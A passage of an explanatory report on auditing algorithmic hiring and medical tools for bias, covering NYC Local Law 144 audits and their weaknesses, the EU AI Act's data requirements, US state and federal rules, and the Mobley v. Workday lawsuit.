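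The people affected have the strongest claim to be heard because they bear the errors, but they won't all agree, even within one group. Chouldechova notes that equalising false positive rates at the same precision can help people who won't reoffend while widening the gap among those who will. Similarly, a diagnostic model that raises fewer false alarms but misses more diagnoses helps healthy patients at the expense of ill ones. Patients' answers are more useful before a test, when they don't yet know whether they are ill, than after a diagnosis. Rejected applicants are harder to consult because they rarely know that a model rejected them and have no organisation to speak for them.

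Some researchers hope to make the choice easier by finding a better model. Many models can be about equally accurate overall but differ widely in how they treat groups. Suppose a developer trains 50 models that are all between 80% and 80.5% accurate, with impact ratios from 0.62 to 0.85. The developer could hardly justify using the one at 0.62. US law gives employers some reason to search for a better model, since a challenger can win by pointing to a "less discriminatory alternative" of this kind. Raghavan and Kim say that very few cases succeed this way. One reason is that an applicant usually can't train 50 versions of the employer's model.

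The search should be a routine part of an audit, and employers and regulators are much better placed to demand it than applicants are. The developer needs to test the chosen model again on new data, because the best of 50 results is probably partly due to luck. Biased labels can also lead the developer to reject a fairer model because it seems less accurate. Someone still has to choose which gap to reduce and how much accuracy to give up. The exploring model in *Hiring as Exploration*, for example, picked far more Black and Hispanic applicants for interview, but with somewhat lower estimated hiring success. Whether that makes it an acceptable alternative depends on what a failed interview costs the employer, and on how much weight the person deciding gives to the applicants whom the other model would never have selected.

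## Do the audits required by law examine data and objectives?

Few legally required audits examine training data and objectives. New York City's law on hiring software requires a yearly audit, but only of the software's outputs. The EU's AI Act will require developers to examine their training data and document what a model optimises, but those duties start in December 2027 for hiring tools and August 2028 for medical devices. In the United States, evidence about data and objectives is most likely to come out in lawsuits, such as the one against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for other companies.

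| Rules | Training data | Target | Outputs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No requirement | No requirement | Yearly comparison by sex and race | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 |
| EU AI Act, hiring tools | Developer must examine them for bias | Developer must document it | Developer must test accuracy | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
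| EU AI Act, medical devices | Same | Same | Same | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| California's employment rules | Employers must keep data used to build or customise a tool for them | No requirement | Testing counts as evidence in a lawsuit | In force since October 2025 |

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers in the city from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. For a tool that selects people, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.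 The employer must publish these figures on its website, along with the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date it began using the tool.

Counting how many applicants score above the median can miss differences in who gets interviewed. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's interview rate is a quarter of men's.

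The rule gives an example in which an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the white applicants, 37.5% score above the median, compared with 64.2% of the Hispanic applicants, a ratio of 0.58. Asian women have the lowest rate, with 3 of 12 above the median. The employer doesn't have to explain what "culture fit" means, which past employees the tool learned it from, or whether it is related to job performance.

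The employer could also publish those figures and keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law doesn't require any specific action in response to an audit's results, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. It also confirms that the employer, not the vendor, is responsible for making sure an audit takes place. The employer is less likely than the vendor to have seen the training data.

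Many uses of hiring software fall outside the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer needs no audit if it gives a score and an interview equal weight, or if it uses software only to search a résumé bank and invite people to apply. The required calculations also leave out age and disability.

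The city's rule depends partly on federal standards that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has voted to drop. Its racial categories come from the form that large companies use to report their workers' race, and it describes its calculations as consistent with the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The formulas don't need federal approval, but the city may have to write its own list of categories.

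### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, though an industry report found that more than 98% used applicant-tracking software. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the missing audits don't prove that the other companies broke it.

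In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Several were missing this information for far more people than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If an employer selected *s* of the *n* applicants it knows belong to a group, and *x* others are of unknown group, then

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{possible selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

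The lower limit assumes that everyone with missing data belonged to the group and was rejected, and the upper limit assumes they all belonged to it and were selected.

The city's own example of a résumé-screening audit shows how wide this range can be. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. The calculation excludes another 250 people the tool assessed, whose sex or race was unknown. Under the extreme assumption that all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. If they had the same racial mix as everyone else, about 38 would be Black, and the ratio could still be as low as 0.77.

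In the published audits that disclosed how many people had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, compared with 28% if the people with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors also compare selection rates for people who did and didn't disclose their group, which would narrow the range.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants and selects 40 of the men. Nine of them select 40 of the women, but the tenth selects only 10. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.25 at the tenth employer but about 0.93 (370/400) in the pooled data, and all ten can publish the pooled ratio. The rule allows this if each employer gave the auditor its own data, even if the data cover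 different types of job. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website. Some companies' reports on HireVue tools contained many identical results, which pooling might explain.

An auditor can use test data when the employer doesn't have enough real data. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires only an explanation of where the test data came from. Only 16% of the reports used test data, but some of those reports were nearly worthless as evidence. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. With enough applicants, random scores put about half of every group above the median, regardless of how the real tool would score them.

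The rule on test data also discourages employers from asking applicants their race. The city sensibly doesn't let auditors guess it, so an employer that has screened thousands of people without asking may have too little usable data, and is then allowed to use test data instead. Asking would produce a better audit but also increase the risk of an embarrassing result.

In 53% of the published audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, an unfavorable result that always came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together. But some companies made broad claims that their audits couldn't support. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version didn't report the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants,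 and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had given a failing result.

### How well the city has enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the right department.

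Enforcement is likely to become stricter. The city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's advice to clients, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division. It advises companies to list all the automated hiring tools they use. A company that has no audit could accumulate fines quickly, since they can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

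An employer can comply fully with this law without anyone examining a model's training data or what it predicts, so even perfect enforcement wouldn't reveal either.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and many medical devices. Article 10 requires developers to check their training data for biases that could harm people's health, affect their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures against those biases. The article also covers where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them. The data must represent the people the system will serve and, as far as possible, be complete and free of errors.

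Article 10 also covers the assumptions developers make about what their data measure. For example, the developer of a model that ranks patients by predicted spending would have to write down its assumption that spending measures medical need. The act's required technical documentation must also describe what the system is designed to optimise. These duties are closer to a target audit than anything in New York's law.

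However, a developer could state the assumption that managers' ratings measure good work without checking whether managers underrate some groups. A regulator could object that the developer hadn't examined the ratings for bias, but the act doesn't require developers to compare their target with other possible ones, which is how Obermeyer and colleagues showed what was wrong with using costs.

Developers of hiring tools will also assess their own compliance. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act, outside assessors currently have a role only for stand-alone systems that use biometric data. Makers of higher-risk medical devices already need an outside assessment under device law. Public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law will be able to request a developer's documents through the authority that supervises the market.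 A rejected applicant will have no such right to see the training data, but could complain to one of those bodies.

The amendments postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the publication date as 24 July 2026, and the changes took effect three days later. The duties now apply to stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, from 2 December 2027, and to AI covered by the EU's product safety laws from 2 August 2028.

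The later date applies to medical devices that need an outside assessment, including most software that helps doctors make a diagnosis, because the device regulations are among those product laws. This could change again. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the device regulations to another part of the act, where most of the act's requirements would no longer apply directly to these devices.

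Some systems may never have to comply. The European Parliament and Council exempt systems that are already on the market by the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same tool to new customers without meeting the data requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change. For private employers, the exemption could depend on whether retraining a model on new records counts as a significant change to its design.

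EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information, such as a person's ethnicity or health, which makes it hard to compare how a model treats different groups. The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who were looking for bias. The new Article 4a, already in force, usefully extends this exception to employers and hospitals that use such systems, and to developers and users of other AI. Sex and age don't count as sensitive information, so comparing groups by either was already easier.

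Article 4a allows such a check but doesn't require one, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out. Anyone relying on it must first consider whether less sensitive or synthetic data would do, limit who can see the sensitive data, and delete them when no longer needed. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, stresses that the processing must be "strictly necessary". That should be easier to show for an audit of labels than for a simple counterfactual test, because made-up résumés are enough to check whether a model reacts to a name, but not whether managers underrated real employees from one ethnic group.

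The amendments also weakened public scrutiny. A vendor that decides its listed system isn't high-risk still has to enter it in a public database, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or name the countries where it sells the system. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, argues that this will make such systems hard to track across countries. Outsiders will also have less information for challenging a vendor's claim that its hiring tool isn't high-risk.

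### The United States has several partial rules

Colorado came closest to adopting an American version of Article 10. Its 2024 act would have required developers to describe their training data and how they had checked the sources for bias, and would have required employers to carry out regular impact assessments. The state has since repealed that act and replaced it with a law that applies from 1 January 2027, so auditors can't count on the documents the 2024 act would have required.

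California's Civil Rights Council rules, in force since October 2025, don't require an audit, but an employer accused of discrimination can cite its testing for bias in court, and the applicant can cite a lack of it. The quality, scope and date of the testing matter, as does what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, along with any data used to build or customise tools used for those decisions. This could matter more than a yearly table of ratios, because a court can only order an employer to hand over records that still exist.

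Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, require employers to give notice of certain uses of AI and prohibit discriminatory uses. The amendments also bar employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected attribute. That rule covers one of a model's inputs, and comparing selection rates alone would not identify that input.

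The federal government has moved in the other direction. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that apply equally to everyone but put one group at a disadvantage. Most cases about hiring models will probably be of this kind, because few employers deliberately use a model to reject women. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the order criticised Colorado's act by name. Neither order changed the Civil Rights Act, so applicants can still sue, but the government will give them less help in obtaining an employer's records.

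Federal health rules cover more of how a model works, but not all of it. From May 2025, a 2024 rule required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Such a search would have found the race multiplier in the old kidney equation, but it would have missed the care-management algorithm that predicted costs, because that algorithm didn't use race as an input. The rule's broader ban on discrimination would still have covered the algorithm, but someone would have had to notice the problem.

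Starting in January 2025, another rule required makers of certified health-record software to tell hospitals how the predictive tools they supply were developed and tested. The health department proposed removing that requirement in December 2025. If it is removed, a hospital will have to negotiate for the same information in its contract.

The Food and Drug Administration regulates software that analyses medical images. Companies bring most of these products to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, so a new product may share the older one's weaknesses. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency advised companies to describe their training data, explain how they established the correct answers, and report results for different groups of patients. These disclosures would cover labels as well as outputs, but such guidance isn't binding.

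### What the Workday case could reveal

*Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action filed in 2023, alleges that Workday's software discriminated against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. On 22 June 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed most of the recently added claims to proceed, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. She held that California's anti-discrimination law can protect applicants in other states and countries, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it.

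Lin also allowed a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities by using "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment history. Someone who stopped working for cancer treatment may have a year-long gap. A model could learn to mark down applicants with gaps without having any information about their health.

Comparing selection rates might not catch this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have a disability. Forty of them have an employment gap, as do 90 of the other 900. The model passes 50% of people without a gap and 20% of people with one.

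| | With a disability | Without a disability |
|---|---|---|
| Have a gap, and pass | 8 of 40 | 18 of 90 |
| Have no gap, and pass | 30 of 60 | 405 of 810 |
| All who pass | 38 of 100 | 423 of 900 |

The selection rates are 38% and 47%, for an impact ratio of 0.81, so the model would satisfy the four-fifths rule. But a disabled applicant with a gap has a 20% chance of passing, and the gap may have no bearing on the job. An employer can't fully justify this by showing that it treats people without disabilities who have gaps the same way, because the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts hiring criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless they are related to the job and necessary for the business.

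Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools don't make hiring decisions. It also says that the tools use only qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability, and that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they don't harm protected groups. The statement about qualifications doesn't settle the proxy claim, because a model could treat continuous employment as a qualification. The ruling doesn't settle it either, because at this stage the judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation.

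If the case continues, the plaintiffs can ask Workday for evidence that no audit under Local Law 144 would produce. A list of the model's inputs would show whether it receives employment dates or a measure of employment gaps. The plaintiffs' experts could then ask to run a counterfactual test, scoring the same résumé with and without a gap. This test would be especially useful for detecting disability bias, because many applicants don't disclose a disability, so employers can't calculate reliable selection rates for disabled applicants.

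The labels may be more important than the inputs. If a model learned from employers' past decisions, it may have copied a habit of avoiding people with gaps in their work history. If it learned from later job performance, Workday could check whether people with gaps did worse once hired. Internal emails and design documents might show who chose the labels and what alternatives they considered. Workday's tests would show whether the company had looked at disability and which data it had used.

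A lawsuit is a slow way to obtain this evidence, and this one is already more than three years old. Courts often let companies keep technical documents confidential, and a settlement could leave the public with no information about the model's target. Claims Journal reports few such cases, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing that an employer used AI. New York's notice requirement helps inform applicants, even if the audit itself is weak.

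### Are broader audits worth the cost?

Critics of narrow audits worry about "audit washing", in which a company uses a limited check to suggest that its product is fair. Gerchick and colleagues found claims on vendors' and auditors' websites that show this happens. It is less clear how much harm it does. Their study didn't measure whether employers became less careful or applicants less likely to complain after reading an audit.

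Narrow audits have also produced information that would otherwise have stayed private, including the low impact ratios in more than half of the published audits, so abolishing them would be a mistake. A simple improvement would be to require each audit to state prominently what the auditor didn't examine. A vendor would find it much harder to advertise its tool as free of bias if the audit included the sentence "We did not check the training data or whether the score predicts good work."

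Companies object that broader audits would be expensive and would expose trade secrets. Cost is a reasonable concern, especially for small firms. The European Parliament and Council cited the burden of complying without finished technical standards as a reason for postponing the AI Act's requirements. But much of the work needs doing only once for each model. If a vendor with 500 clients paid $200,000 to have its training data and target examined, the cost would be $400 per client. Each employer would still need to check the outputs for its own applicants, and a model customised with one employer's data would need its own examination.

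New York makes hundreds of employers responsible for a product whose inner workings they may have no right to inspect. This is a good reason to place the duty to examine data on vendors, as the EU does with developers, and leave employers responsible for how they use the tool.

The argument about trade secrets is stronger for some kinds of information than others. A model's parameters and source code may be valuable to competitors, and a detailed list of what raises an applicant's score could help applicants game the model. Training records also contain personal information about employees. But auditors can examine this material in confidence, and pymetrics let outside researchers read its source code. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors could instead run any tests they like through a remote connection, without seeing the parameters.

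It is much harder to justify keeping the target secret. A competitor would gain little from learning that a model predicts "managers' ratings after one year" or "whether a recruiter offered an interview", but an applicant or regulator could then ask about that target's known weaknesses. Gerchick and colleagues' ten recommendations for future laws don't include publishing the target or checking that it measures good work, although their proposal to give auditors more access would make that check easier.

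Requiring broader audits could also backfire if employers can still decide that the law doesn't cover them. More expensive audits would give employers more reason to avoid them, and an employer may only need to say that its recruiters give the score no more weight than anything else. New York would do better to cover every tool that can reject an applicant, and require employers to register each one with the city, before asking more of the few companies that publish audits.
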